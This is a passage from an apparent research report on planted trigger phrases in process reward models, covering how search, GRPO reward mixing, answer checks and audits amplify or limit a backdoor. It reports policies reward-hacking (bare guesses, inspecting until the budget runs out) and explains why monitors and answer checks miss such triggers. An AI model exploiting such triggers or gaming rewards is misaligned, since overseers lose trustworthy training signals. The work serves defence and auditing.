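Some searches, such as *particle filtering*, draw prefixes at random. Particle filtering extends each prefix in a set by one step, weights it by its PRM score, and draws the next set in proportion to the weights, so a prefix may be copied several times or disappear. The usual weight in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the exponential of the score, so a prefix that scores 0.99 is only 1.2 times as likely to be drawn as one that scores 0.8. At these scores, and with carry-over, copies of one triggered prefix among 16 would make up roughly a quarter of the set after nine draws, on average, whereas in the beam search above they filled the whole beam after one round.

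Giannone and colleagues found that particle filtering often collapses onto a few early prefixes because PRMs give overconfident scores early in a solution. Their fix flattens the weights whenever diversity falls. They acknowledge that it can't correct "a consistently inaccurate signal", which is what a carry-over trigger produces.

*LATTS* (Uscidda, Trager and colleagues, 2025) accepts each proposed step with a probability equal to its PRM score, without comparing it to other candidates. If a step is rejected, the policy tries again, up to 32 times, after which the search can delete the previous step and redo it. A triggered step is almost certain to pass, but the search looks at few steps. If it accepts half of all proposals, a ten-step solution takes about 20 proposals, and the trigger phrase appears in about 2% of searches. On a hard problem where only a tenth pass, it appears in about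 9%. Deleting the previous step could also remove a one-step trigger, if the steps after it keep failing. A carry-over trigger would avoid being deleted this way, because the steps after it would all pass.

*GPRM* (2026) is at the other extreme, with a PRM that scores a step together with the text that follows it. Before each choice, the policy generates eight complete continuations, and the search keeps one step from one of them. For a ten-step solution, the PRM processes 440 new steps in total. Nobody has tested whether a phrase anywhere in the continuation can raise the current step's score. If it can, a trigger could determine which step the search keeps and then be discarded with the rest of the continuation, leaving no trace in the solution.

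The table compares these designs for a ten-step solution and a phrase that has a 0.001 chance of appearing in each step. The wider beam has twelve continuations per prefix, the largest setting in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*.

| Search | New steps the PRM reads | Chance that the phrase appears |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled solution, no search | 10 (unscored) | 1% |
| Accept or retry, half accepted | about 20 | 2% |
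| Best-of-16 | 160 | 15% |
| Beam search, four kept, four continuations each | 160 | 15% |
| Greedy search with eight full continuations | 440 | 36% |
| Beam search, four kept, twelve continuations each | 480 | 38% |

A larger search budget therefore gives a rare phrase more chances to appear, even if the policy never becomes more likely to write it.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest theoretical analogue of a one-step trigger. A generator writes strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and a string is correct if it contains no *c*. The verifier is accurate except that it overvalues a prefix by a factor of 1 + ε whenever its last letter is *a*. A sampler that follows these scores writes *a* slightly more often than *b* at every position, when it should write them equally often. The distance between its output distribution and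 the correct one grows at least in proportion to ε times the square root of the string's length, until it nears its maximum. In the beam search above, accurate scores after the trigger removed the flawed branch. Here an extra *a* doesn't make a string incorrect, so later scores don't penalise it and the bias accumulates.

Rohatgi and colleagues correct this with random backtracking. At each move, the sampler may go forward to a new step, with odds that depend on that step's score, or back to the previous prefix, with odds that depend on the current prefix's score. An inflated score makes the sampler more likely both to enter a prefix and to leave it, so the two effects offset each other. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the finished strings follow the right distribution if the scores of finished strings are exact and every other score is within a factor of 1 + ε of its true value.

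That proof is of limited use against a trigger. The number of moves it requires grows with the fourth power of the error factor, so a trigger that raises a score from 0.2 to 0.99 would multiply the number of moves by about 600. If the prefix can't lead to a right answer, its true value is zero, so no finite factor describes the error and the guarantee doesn't apply.

### How search selects favourable errors

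A PRM without a backdoor also makes mistakes, and search tends to pick the candidates it overrates most. Joo and Klabjan calculate how often this makes a greedy search fail. They call a prefix viable if it can still lead to the correct answer. They assume that a PRM's score is the prefix's true value plus a bounded bias and random noise. The noise is normally distributed and independent across candidates, and both kinds of error shrink or stay the same as the solution gets longer.

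With v viable candidates and d dead ends, the chance that the search picks a dead end is at least

Φ(λ/σ)ᵛ × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)ᵈ]

Here σ is the spread of the noise, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Γ is the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any dead end before noise. The first factor is the chance that noise lifts no viable candidate by more than a cut-off λ. The second is the chance that noise lifts at least one dead end far enough to beat every viable candidate. The formula holds for every λ, so one can choose the λ that gives the highest bound.

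With four viable candidates, twelve dead ends and a lead equal to the spread of the noise, the chance of a wrong pick is at least 14%. If every step of a ten-step solution were like this, the search would lose the path to the right answer at least 78% of the time. With one viable candidate and 15 dead ends, the lower bound for a single step rises to 49%. A weak policy is therefore more exposed, because it offers fewer good candidates and more bad ones that might score highest by chance. Sampling more candidates may not help, because it also adds more bad ones.

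Keeping several prefixes does help, because the search fails only if enough dead ends beat every viable candidate at once. With four places in the beam, the bound in the first example falls from 14% to under 1%. (These are minimum failure rates, so the true rates could be higher.)

### Why a trigger is different from noise

A wider beam protects against scoring errors only if they are independent. With independent noise, a lucky score for one prefix doesn't predict the scores of its continuations. A carry-over trigger gives every descendant the same bonus, so a single appearance of the trigger fills four places in the beam one round later. This error doesn't average out with more sampling or shrink with depth.

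The formula still holds for a poisoned PRM if the trigger's effect stays within the assumed limit on bias, but it gives little information about the trigger. Γ compares the best viable candidate with the worst dead end, so inflating the score of another dead end does not change Γ. The bound then includes only failures due to noise.

Joo and Klabjan treat shared errors separately, with a model in which similar prefixes have similar errors. Their remedy, maximin search, replaces the ranking in a beam search. It looks for the set of prefixes with the highest value of

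sum of scores − B × √S

where S is the total similarity among the kept prefixes and B sets the strength of the penalty. If errors vary smoothly between similar prefixes, the penalty equals the largest total error that the set could contain. The search therefore gives up a little score to avoid keeping four versions of the same idea. It measures similarity by the angle between the PRM's internal states for two prefixes.

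Maximin search was tested with two small policies and the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, on four mathematics benchmarks and at two budgets. It was best or tied for best in 14 of 16 settings and added only 0.27% to the running time at the smaller budget. On MATH-500, it beat ordinary PRM-guided beam search by 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points. The reported average relative gains are 17 to 35%, but the accuracies in the results table give averages of only about 3 to 28%. Most of the average gain comes from the AIME benchmarks, which have 30 problems each. One of those AIME gains is uncertain, because accuracy on AIME 2024 rises from 6.7% to 13.3% in the text but from 7.8% to 8.9% in the table.

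Maximin search also held up well under artificial noise. On 100 problems, with noise of standard deviation 1, ordinary beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. But the noise was independent for each score, so the test did not measure the effect of a shared bias.

Would the penalty keep a clean branch alive after a carry-over trigger? A further theorem gives a condition. Suppose dead ends fill a beam of four, each at least α similar to the lowest-scoring one, while the best viable candidate is at most β similar to them. The search will then reject that beam if the viable candidate trails the lowest-scoring dead end by less than

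¾ × B × (α − β)

The descendants of one triggered prefix share most of their text, so α should be high. If α − β is 0.4, the condition covers gaps up to 0.3 × B. Of the fixed values of B that Joo and Klabjan tried, 0.1 and 0.3 worked best, and they cover gaps up to 0.03 and 0.09. Their search ranks prefixes by average step score. In the earlier example, the gap would be about 0.10 when the triggered descendants first fill the beam in round 4, just above the 0.09 limit, and 0.15 by round 10. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply, though a clean branch could still survive because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

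The default method re-estimates B from how much the scores vary within a solution. A trigger that makes all later scores 0.99 might lower that estimate and so weaken the penalty when it matters most. The similarity measure also comes from the poisoned PRM. This could help, because a phrase that changes the score must also change the internal state that produces it, so triggered prefixes might look alike. An assessor could avoid relying on the poisoned PRM for this by measuring similarity with a separate model.

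Even if a clean branch survives, it may not determine the answer. If three of the four finished solutions contain the trigger, they can outvote the fourth, and a pipeline that returns the highest-scoring solution will choose one of the three. Enforced diversity is probably worth having to reduce ordinary errors, but it would have to preserve several clean branches to defend against a trigger.

*Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different safeguard. Its policy writes each step as a structured calculation, and a program discards steps with wrong arithmetic, types or units before the PRM scores them, so a trigger phrase can't save those steps. Only the PRM's scores rank the remaining steps, which can still use the wrong formula or variable. A trigger could work there, although the rigid format leaves little room for a free-text phrase.

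### Guided search against plain sampling

Experiments with unpoisoned PRMs show that trusting scores of unfinished solutions can badly hurt search. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared PRM-guided beam search with repeated sampling in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, using two 7-billion-parameter policies. On grade-school problems, beam search led by more than 20 percentage points when each method produced one complete solution. It was behind when each produced 16, and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On competition problems, it trailed by nearly 30 points at 32 solutions.

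Their measure is the share of problems for which at least one solution is correct. This favours repeated sampling, which gets credit for a correct answer without having to identify it. But the measure also shows how many good candidates the search discards, which matters for a later vote. In 77 to 89% of the failed value-guided searches they examined, there was a round in which the search had viable prefixes and deleted all of them.

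Cinquin and colleagues measured the accuracy of the final answer instead, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy and its matching PRM on 23 sets of math problems.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, last score | 72.7% |
| Beam search, accumulated scores | 71.9% |
| Beam search, latest score | 71.8% |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates | 71.6% |
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% |
| MCTS | 71.2% |
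| Greedy search, 20 candidates | 71.2% |

Beam search and MCTS weren't significantly worse than best-of-8, but they generated far more text. Greedy search was significantly worse, and more candidates didn't improve it. This is partly because the PRM's scores are less reliable further from the end, so a search that deletes prefixes early relies on the least reliable scores. The scores' correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the last step and 0.37 ten steps earlier.

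Other results comparing beam search with best-of-N are mixed. Giannone and colleagues tested both on AIME 2024 and averaged accuracy over budgets from 2 to 32. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, beam search reached 14.0% and best-of-N reached 20.2%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, beam search did better, at 8.4% against 7.2%. Uscidda and colleagues likewise found beam search the strongest of the standard methods for a 1-billion-parameter policy on MATH-500, although their own method matched its best result with about a fiftieth of the text.

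Newer experiments haven't settled whether PRM-guided beam search is more accurate than best-of-N. In Joo and Klabjan's tests on MATH-500, ordinary PRM-guided beam search scored 2.8 points lower than best-of-N with the Qwen policy at a budget of 16, and 0.2 points lower at 64. With Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini at 64, it scored 0.6 points higher. Guided search seems most useful when the policy is weak or the budget is small. A developer with a strong policy could often switch to best-of-N with a vote and lose little accuracy. This would also remove the early pruning that lets a carry-over trigger take over the search.

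### When the policy learned from the same PRM

The calculations so far assume that the policy rarely writes the phrase. That is reasonable for a team that downloads a poisoned PRM and uses it only to search the outputs of an unrelated model. But some pipelines use the same PRM to train the policy and to guide search. Jin and colleagues present this as an advantage of their method, in which the PRM first helps train the policy and then guides best-of-N, beam search or MCTS.

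If training has made the phrase common, it will appear in the search almost immediately. Suppose a trained policy writes the phrase in 73% of ten-step solutions, as in the earlier example with a fairly weak drift penalty. If the phrase is equally likely at every step, its chance of appearing in any one step is about 12%. At least one of the 16 candidates in the first round would then contain it 88% of the time, rising to 98% by the end of the second round. The difference between one-step and carry-over effects would also fade, because a policy that repeats the phrase in every step can keep every score high.

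Once all candidates contain the trigger phrase, search is about as accurate as picking one of the policy's solutions at random. A score-weighted vote becomes an ordinary majority vote, which may still be quite accurate if training hasn't damaged the policy's reasoning.

Switching to a clean PRM would not stop such a policy from writing the phrase. But the clean PRM would give the phrase no bonus, and it could again score sound steps above flawed ones if the policy still produces any sound steps.

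The PRM in *AIRL-S* might partly correct itself during training, which a PRM with frozen weights cannot do. *AIRL-S* trains the PRM to distinguish reference solutions from the policy's current output, and keeps updating it as the policy changes. If the policy began to overuse a phrase, the phrase would become a sign of the policy's own text and its score should fall. But *AIRL-S* also adds the policy's correct solutions to the reference set, so the phrase could become common there too and no longer help distinguish the two.

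## Whether checking the final answer limits the damage

A pipeline that checks final answers does not rely on the PRM alone. How much the check helps depends on which harm the developer wants to prevent, because a trigger could do three kinds of damage:

- The policy or the search gives a wrong answer, because the PRM rated a flawed solution highly.
- The answer is right, but the reasoning behind it contains an error or has changed in a way the developer did not want.
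- The policy makes a habit of writing the trigger phrase, even in sound solutions.

An outcome check detects only wrong answers. Faulty reasoning behind a right answer still matters if the solution is a proof, if people will read it, or if another model will learn from it. A model that habitually writes the trigger phrase adds only a few words to each solution, but this can leave the PRM unable to tell solutions apart, both in training and in any later search.

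Models trained with outcome rewards already reach many right answers through faulty reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AIME 2024 after training it with outcome rewards. As the model sampled more solutions, the share of problems with at least one right answer kept rising, but the share with at least one fully sound solution was much lower and levelled off near 64 samples. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title. Developers often add a PRM to catch this faulty reasoning, so a trigger would disable the PRM in cases where checking the final answer cannot help.

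### Adding and multiplying the rewards

Suppose GRPO samples four solutions to a problem, two correct and two wrong, and one of each pair contains the trigger phrase. The outcome check gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The PRM gives 0.9 to solutions with the phrase and 0.5 to those without it. The advantages below are from before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

| Solution | Outcome | Process | Sum | Advantage | Product | Advantage |
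|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with trigger | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | +0.7 | 0.9 | +0.55 |
| Correct, no trigger | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | +0.3 | 0.5 | +0.15 |
| Wrong, with trigger | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.35 |
| Wrong, no trigger | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.35 |

When the pipeline adds the rewards, both correct solutions have positive advantages and both wrong ones have negative, so the update reinforces correctness. It also reinforces the phrase, because solutions with the phrase have an average advantage of +0.2, compared with −0.2 for those without it.

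Multiplying the process reward by the final-answer reward gives every wrong solution zero, even if it contains the phrase. The averages shrink to +0.1 and −0.1, but solutions with the phrase still score higher. In general, if a share c of the solutions is correct and the phrase doesn't affect correctness, a phrase that raises the process reward by Δ raises the average combined reward by Δ under addition and by c × Δ under multiplication. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which partly reverses this reduction. After the division, the gap between solutions with and without the phrase is 0.74 under addition and 0.53 under multiplication, so multiplying removes less than a third of it.

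Some pipelines standardise the two rewards separately and then add them, as the GRPO version of PURE in *Stop Summation* does. In the example, this turns each reward into +1 or −1. The correct solution with the phrase gets +2 and the wrong one without it gets −2. The correct solution without the phrase and the wrong one with it both get 0, because a difference of 0.4 in PRM score counts as much as the difference between a correct and a wrong answer.

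The examples so far assume that writing the phrase doesn't make the policy less accurate. If it did, the outcome reward would fall. Suppose the policy solves 60% of problems without the phrase, and the PRM scores are still 0.5 without the phrase and 0.9 with it. If the two rewards are added, the average without the phrase is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. A policy that always writes the phrase gets the same reward if it solves only 20% of problems (0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1). If the rewards are multiplied, the break-even accuracy is 33%. If they are added with the outcome weighted five times as much as the process score, as Gao and colleagues did, it is 52%. Checking the answer therefore limits how much accuracy the policy can lose by writing the phrase, but the limit can be loose.

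### What happens when an easy reward joins a hard one

Experiments with other kinds of extra reward show that a model can learn to pursue the extra reward at the expense of correct answers. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) combined a reward for correct answers with a second reward that was easier to earn. In one setting, the second reward went to responses shorter than 200 tokens. In another, it went to any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the problems had a negative correct answer. The table shows pass@4, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts, for a Qwen3 policy with 1.7 billion parameters.

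| Training reward | Pass@4 with the brevity reward | Pass@4 with the negative-answer reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 48.1% |
| Average of both rewards | 13.8% | 2.6% |
| 90% correctness, 10% second reward | 20.2% | 4.0% |
| Second reward only for correct answers | 45.3% | 49.4% |

With the average of both rewards, the policy learned to write a bare guess of about nine tokens to earn the brevity reward, and it gave negative answers 99.9% of the time to earn the other. Lowering the weight of the second reward did not reliably prevent this. A weight of 10% was safe for negative answers with a 4-billion-parameter policy, which kept a pass@4 of 61.6%, but the smaller policy collapsed at every weight the team tried.

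A trigger phrase should displace correctness less than these rewards did. Li and colleagues prove, in a simplified model of GRPO, that training favours the easier behaviour if the combined reward treats both kinds of success equally, and that this advantage shrinks to zero as the chance of satisfying both rewards at once approaches 1. A policy can add a few words to almost any solution and still solve the problem, whereas a nine-token answer is too short to contain any reasoning.

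The last row of the table is more relevant to the trigger phrase. There, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct one earns 0.5, and a correct one that also satisfies the second reward earns 1. This kept accuracy close to that of correctness-only training, and the policy gave no more negative answers than under that training. But responses became a third shorter, because a short response can also be correct. A response containing the trigger phrase can be correct too, so a pipeline that gives process rewards only for correct answers would probably keep its accuracy while the phrase spread.

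Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H²R*, use a similar rule to train a policy on multi-part mathematics problems. A wrong answer earns zero. A correct one earns

0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p/4)

where p is a language-model judge's rating of the reasoning, from 1 to 5. If a trigger raised the rating from 1 to 4, the reward would rise from 0.7 to 1.0. The fixed part of the reward keeps that gain small, although GRPO enlarges it again in a group where every answer is correct.

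Accuracy was 45.65% with this rule and 39.13% when the team simply combined the two rewards. This gap is weak evidence because only 46 of the 151 problems remained for testing, so the difference is three correct answers (21 versus 18). A firmer finding is that, under the simple combination, 34.2% of wrong responses had a reasoning score of at least 3. Giving no reward for wrong answers removes the incentive to write such responses, whether their high scores come from an accidental weakness or a planted trigger.

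### When every sample has the same outcome

If all the solutions in a group are right, or all are wrong, they get the same outcome reward. Suppose a pipeline weights the outcome reward by w and the process reward by 1 − w. Xu and colleagues show that subtracting the group's mean removes the shared outcome reward. Dividing by the standard deviation then removes the factor 1 − w, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In a group of four wrong solutions, two of which contain the trigger phrase, the advantages are therefore +1 with the phrase and −1 without it, whether the PRM's weight is 50% or 1%. Li and colleagues give this effect as the reason no fixed weight is safe on hard problems.

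How often this happens depends on the difficulty of the problems. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, all G samples in a group have the same outcome with probability

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

For groups of eight, this is under 1% when p is 0.5, but 43% when p is 0.1 or 0.9 and 85% when p is 0.02. The next table shows what determines the update in each case.

| How the pipeline combines the rewards | Mixed outcomes | All wrong | All correct |
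|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | Answer check | Nothing | Nothing |
| Outcome plus process | Both | PRM alone | PRM alone |
| Outcome times process | Both | Nothing | PRM alone |
| PRM only when every sample fails | Answer check | PRM alone | Nothing |

*HaPRL* (2026), which trains agents to search for visual evidence, multiplies the outcome and process rewards, so the process score still ranks the answers in a group when all of them are correct. It presents this as a benefit because a well-grounded answer receives a higher reward than a lucky one. If the PRM were poisoned, however, the trigger would gain influence as the policy improved, because all-correct groups would become more common. In a pipeline that consults the PRM only when every answer in a group is wrong, the trigger would tend to lose influence instead.

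### Using the PRM only after total failure

*VeriGate* follows the rule in the last row of the table. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, it applies ordinary GRPO to the outcome rewards. If every answer is wrong, it switches to the PRM's step scores and computes each step's return using summed credit. It then subtracts the average return over all steps in the group from each return and divides by the standard deviation.

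The PRM still has a lot to decide. With eight samples per problem, the share of problems on which every sample failed was as follows:

| Policy | Problems | Before training | After one pass of GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | MATH | 45.6% | 39.9% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | DAPO-MATH | 82.9% | 78.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | MATH | 41.7% | 39.3% |
| 7 billion parameters | DAPO-MATH | 79.2% | 77.5% |

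On MATH, a phrase that occurs equally often on all problems would therefore get PRM credit in a bit less than half of its appearances. The policy would need roughly twice as much training to collect the same number of rewarded examples, which would delay the habit of using the phrase but not prevent it. On DAPO-MATH, the rule would hardly delay the habit. The affected problems are also the hard ones, where the policy makes most of its mistakes. The habit could spread to other problems too, since the same network solves them all. On problems with mixed outcomes, the answer check would discourage the phrase only if the phrase made wrong answers more likely.

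The gate does greatly reduce the damage from an unpoisoned PRM. These are the average accuracies of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome only, GRPO | 24.8% |
| Outcome only, Dr.GRPO | 26.6% |
| Product of PRM scores | 10.0% |
| Product of PRM scores, only when every sample fails | 26.7% |
| PRM step credit without the gate | 21.7% |
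| PRM step credit with the gate | 27.8% |

*VeriGate* reports improvements over GRPO of about 20% for this policy and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Those figures average the relative gains on each benchmark, while average accuracy rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. The larger policy's biggest relative gain, 50% on AIME, amounts to one more solved problem out of 30. Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that needs no PRM, comes within 1.2 points of the gated method on the smaller policy. A developer who doesn't trust a PRM's source could often do without it and lose little accuracy.

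The case for the PRM is stronger on problems that the policy never solves. In a separate experiment, the team kept only the 2,969 MATH problems on which every sample still failed after one pass of GRPO. A policy trained on these problems with outcome rewards averaged 14.9% on the six benchmarks, compared with 24.7% for one trained with the gated PRM. Outcome rewards provide almost no signal on such problems, so the developer has to either trust the PRM or accept that the policy will learn little from them.

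### Why the invariance theorem does not cover a trigger

*VeriGate* also offers a theorem as protection against reward hacking. Suppose a change in the policy's writing turns every return c in a group into a × c + b, where a is positive and both a and b are the same for all samples and steps. The average return becomes a × (average) + b, and the standard deviation becomes a × (standard deviation). Both a and b then cancel, so a style that inflates all scores equally leaves the advantages unchanged.

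A trigger that appears in only some of the samples does not meet this condition. For example, four wrong solutions might have two steps each, with a PRM score of 0.5 for every step. The returns are then 1.0 for the first step and 0.5 for the second, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. If one solution contains the trigger in its second step, that step's score might rise to 0.9.

| | Return of step 1 | Return of step 2 | Advantage of step 1 | Advantage of step 2 |
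|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution with the trigger | 1.4 | 0.9 | +1.81 | +0.16 |
| Each of the other three | 1.0 | 0.5 | +0.49 | −1.15 |

The update now favours the triggered step over the other solutions' second steps, and the step before it over their first steps. If all four solutions contained the trigger in the second step, every return would rise by 0.4 and the advantages would go back to +1 and −1. The theorem would then apply, but the policy would already have learned the phrase. In longer solutions, the theorem might not apply even if every solution contained the trigger, because a trigger in the middle raises the returns of that step and earlier ones but not of later ones. *VeriGate* acknowledges that systematic PRM biases can still affect the updates on problems where every sample fails.

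### Known answers for a tenth of the problems

Many problems have no answer that a program can check. *Stop Summation* simulates this by removing the known answers from all but about 800 of its 8,000 training problems. The policy received the PRM's reward on every problem and the outcome reward only on those with answers.

Combining known answers with the PRM's rewards helped only with minimum credit. With summed credit, training collapsed at update 25, just as it did without known answers. With minimum credit, training remained stable and avoided the late failure that had ended the PRM-only run. The best saved version of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged 53.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for training on known answers alone. Most of that gain comes from AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5% instead of 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the mixed rewards averaged 46.0%,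 compared with 45.3% for known answers alone. Two other base models also did best with the mixed rewards, by 2 to 3 points over the next-best option, so the benefit is probably real but modest.

A few known answers were enough to stabilise the training because the failures they prevented were responses such as "Thank you.", which the PRM scored highly but which never contain a right answer. Such a response lost the outcome reward whenever it appeared on a problem with a known answer, and the policy learned to avoid it on the other problems too. Adding a trigger phrase to an otherwise normal solution would not reduce the outcome reward. It would gain process reward on all 8,000 problems, and 90% of them would have no outcome reward to offset that gain. The result is therefore good evidence that a few known answers can prevent a collapse into empty text, but weak evidence that they would stop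 a planted trigger.

An answer check can also reinforce bad text directly. In one run with doubled process rewards, repetitive solutions began to pass the check, and the run collapsed soon after. The check gave these solutions full reward because it tested only the answer. The team tried giving zero reward to correct solutions that a program flagged as repetitive, but this helped little because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the program missed.

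### Fading out the process reward

A developer can also use the PRM early in training and then phase it out. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tried this with agents that edit film trailers, training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 50 updates on 716 tasks. A general language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored every turn, and a separate reward depended on the finished edit. The weight of the process reward stayed at 0.5 in one run and fell from 0.5 to zero between updates 20 and 30 in another.

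| Training reward | Overall score | Attempts cut off by a budget limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Outcome plus process, fixed weight | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Outcome plus process, faded out | 0.447 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The judge rewarded careful inspection, and the agent learned to keep inspecting until it ran out of budget. Fading out the process reward avoided most of this. Nearly all of the advantage over outcome-only training came from the longest type of task, where the score was 0.293 compared with 0.201. The average for the other three types was 0.568 compared with 0.559. These scores average four evaluations of each final model, not four training runs. The team also chose the fading period after seeing when the fixed-weight run went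 wrong, so a developer who has not watched a run fail would have to guess the timing.

Fading limits how many times a trigger is rewarded. With 512 solutions per update, as in *Stop Summation*, a phrase in 1 of every 1,000 solutions would appear about 10 times in the 20 updates before fading begins, compared with 256 times in a full run of 500 updates. Ten appearances would probably be too few for the model to learn to produce the phrase. A phrase that starts in 1 of every 10 solutions would appear about 1,000 times before fading begins, which might be enough.

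A habit learned from a reward can persist after the reward is removed. Twenty updates after the process reward reached zero, the trailer-editing agent still viewed 130 video frames per task, compared with 84 under outcome-only training. It also wrote explicit self-corrections in 36% of its turns, compared with 19%. These behaviours may have helped with the task, in which case the outcome reward would have sustained them. The outcome reward would not sustain a useless phrase, but it would not penalise it either. A penalty for drifting from the original model would gradually make the phrase rare again, but not every pipeline applies one, and *VeriGate* set its penalty to zero.

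The order of the rewards also matters. Instead of fading out process rewards, Xu and colleagues train on outcome rewards alone for 50 updates before introducing process rewards. Their process rewards are rule-based, but with a learned PRM this schedule would leave the end of training exposed to a backdoor, with no later updates to correct the result.

### Checking answers after a search

A check on the output of a search can stop a wrong answer from reaching the user, if one is available. The correct answer isn't known at that stage, so the check has to be something like a test suite for a program or a proof checker for a formal proof.

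With best-of-N, the pipeline can run the check on all N solutions and let the PRM rank only those that pass. A trigger could then change which passing solution the PRM ranks first, but it couldn't make the pipeline choose one that fails. If the pipeline checks only the PRM's top choice, it has to keep the other solutions in case that one fails.

Beam search may leave no correct solution to choose. In the earlier example of a carry-over trigger, all four finished solutions continued the same flawed prefix. The check can reject all four, but it can't restore the branches that the search deleted, so the pipeline has to search again. Since the trigger took over about 13% of those searches, it would take over two independent searches in a row only about 1.7% of the time, so a second attempt would usually avoid it. But if the policy had learned to write the phrase habitually, the second attempt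 would probably fail in the same way.

The failures would also be easy to overlook. In the earlier example, the trigger lowered search accuracy from 80% to about 77%. The check would therefore reject only about three more searches in every hundred, and a rejection does not show whether the trigger or the problem's difficulty caused the failure.

### When the answer check is a model

Everything so far assumes that the check recognises a wrong answer. Simple programs can do this for numbers, with some mistakes, but proofs and open questions often require another language model. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* found that judge models often accept a response that consists only of a colon or an opener such as "Thought process:", even when they have the reference answer. The affected models included GPT-o1 and Claude-4, and newer judges may do better. Training judges on truncated responses labelled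 as wrong reduced the problem.

One of the openers that fooled the judges was "Let's solve this problem step by step." In the training run by Tiwari and colleagues, the Qwen PRM gave almost the same sentence a perfect score. Nobody planted either weakness, but one sentence could exploit both models even though they do different jobs. A PRM and an answer judge built from the same base model might also share a planted trigger.

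In the four-sample example, if the phrase also makes the answer judge accept a wrong solution, the multiplied rewards become 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and 0. The wrong solution with the phrase then has an advantage of +0.325, the same as the correct solution with the phrase, while the correct solution without it has −0.075. Training would then push the policy away from correct solutions that lack the phrase.

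An assessor should therefore find out which model checks the answers. Tu and colleagues describe a judge model that evaluates both the answer and the reasoning, so one phrase might raise both parts of the reward. *HaPRL* has a separate answer judge. Zhao and colleagues also use different models for the two rewards, but both are versions of Gemini and might share some weaknesses.

A check that isn't a language model can also train the policy to give wrong answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, trained a small Qwen model to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. Their check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which those two were right and the rest wrong. At first, the model gave a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that failed the check. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of its answers passed the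 check and 2.2% were correct.

The logs of such a run can't reliably expose the problem. Moya and colleagues prove that the record of prompts, responses and check results would look the same whether every accepted response was correct or some were not, so no monitor can guarantee to tell the two cases apart from that record without further information about correctness. The proof holds for any definition of a correct response, as long as the check accepts every response that meets it. "A right answer with sound reasoning" is one such definition if the check tests the answer accurately, so good outcome rewards can't rule out that the policy has learned faulty reasoning.

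Information from outside the check can help. In the digit experiment, the team compared some of the accepted answers with the truth and adjusted the updates to make the errors they found less likely, while preserving the overall rise in acceptance. 97.2% of answers were correct when the team audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when it audited a random quarter. These audits contained no mistakes, which would be hard to achieve for long mathematical arguments. In a PRM pipeline, audits of the reasoning could penalise a triggered step that contains an error, but they would not penalise the trigger phrase in a sound solution. To discourage use of the phrase itself, the auditors would have to know which phrase to look for.

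## How to test a process reward model for a planted trigger

An auditor can begin by checking where the PRM came from, which takes little effort, and then run more demanding tests of its behaviour. None of these tests can prove that a PRM has no trigger, because almost any phrase could be one and each test covers only some phrases. They work better together, since one test can supply candidate phrases for another. Nobody appears to have published a trial of them on a PRM with a planted trigger, so most of the detection limits below come from calculation.

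### Trace the labels and weights

The auditor first lists everyone who could write the solutions, label them or edit the files afterwards, and compares checksums of the data and weights at each handover. This takes a few hours and can reveal a swapped or altered file, but not false labels from someone whose job was to write them, so the auditor also has to recheck the labels on a sample of steps.

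Suppose a dataset has 800,000 step labels, of which about 10% are wrong by accident and another 0.1%, or 800, are false approvals of steps that contain a trigger phrase. A random sample of 3,000 steps would contain about 300 accidental errors and three poisoned labels. Only their shared wording would distinguish those three from the accidental errors. If the phrase otherwise occurs in one step in 10,000, it would appear only 0.03 times on average among the 300 accidental errors, so three appearances would be conspicuous. They wouldn't be proof, though, because in a dataset with 100,000 phrases that rare, there is a fair chance that one of them would turn up three times among the errors by accident.

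The auditor can then collect all of the roughly 880 steps that contain the phrase and recheck 30 of them. About 27 would have false labels, compared with three for an ordinary phrase. At two minutes per step, the first sample takes 100 hours of skilled work and the follow-up takes one hour. If the poisoned share were 0.01% instead, the first sample would have about a 74% chance of containing no poisoned labels.

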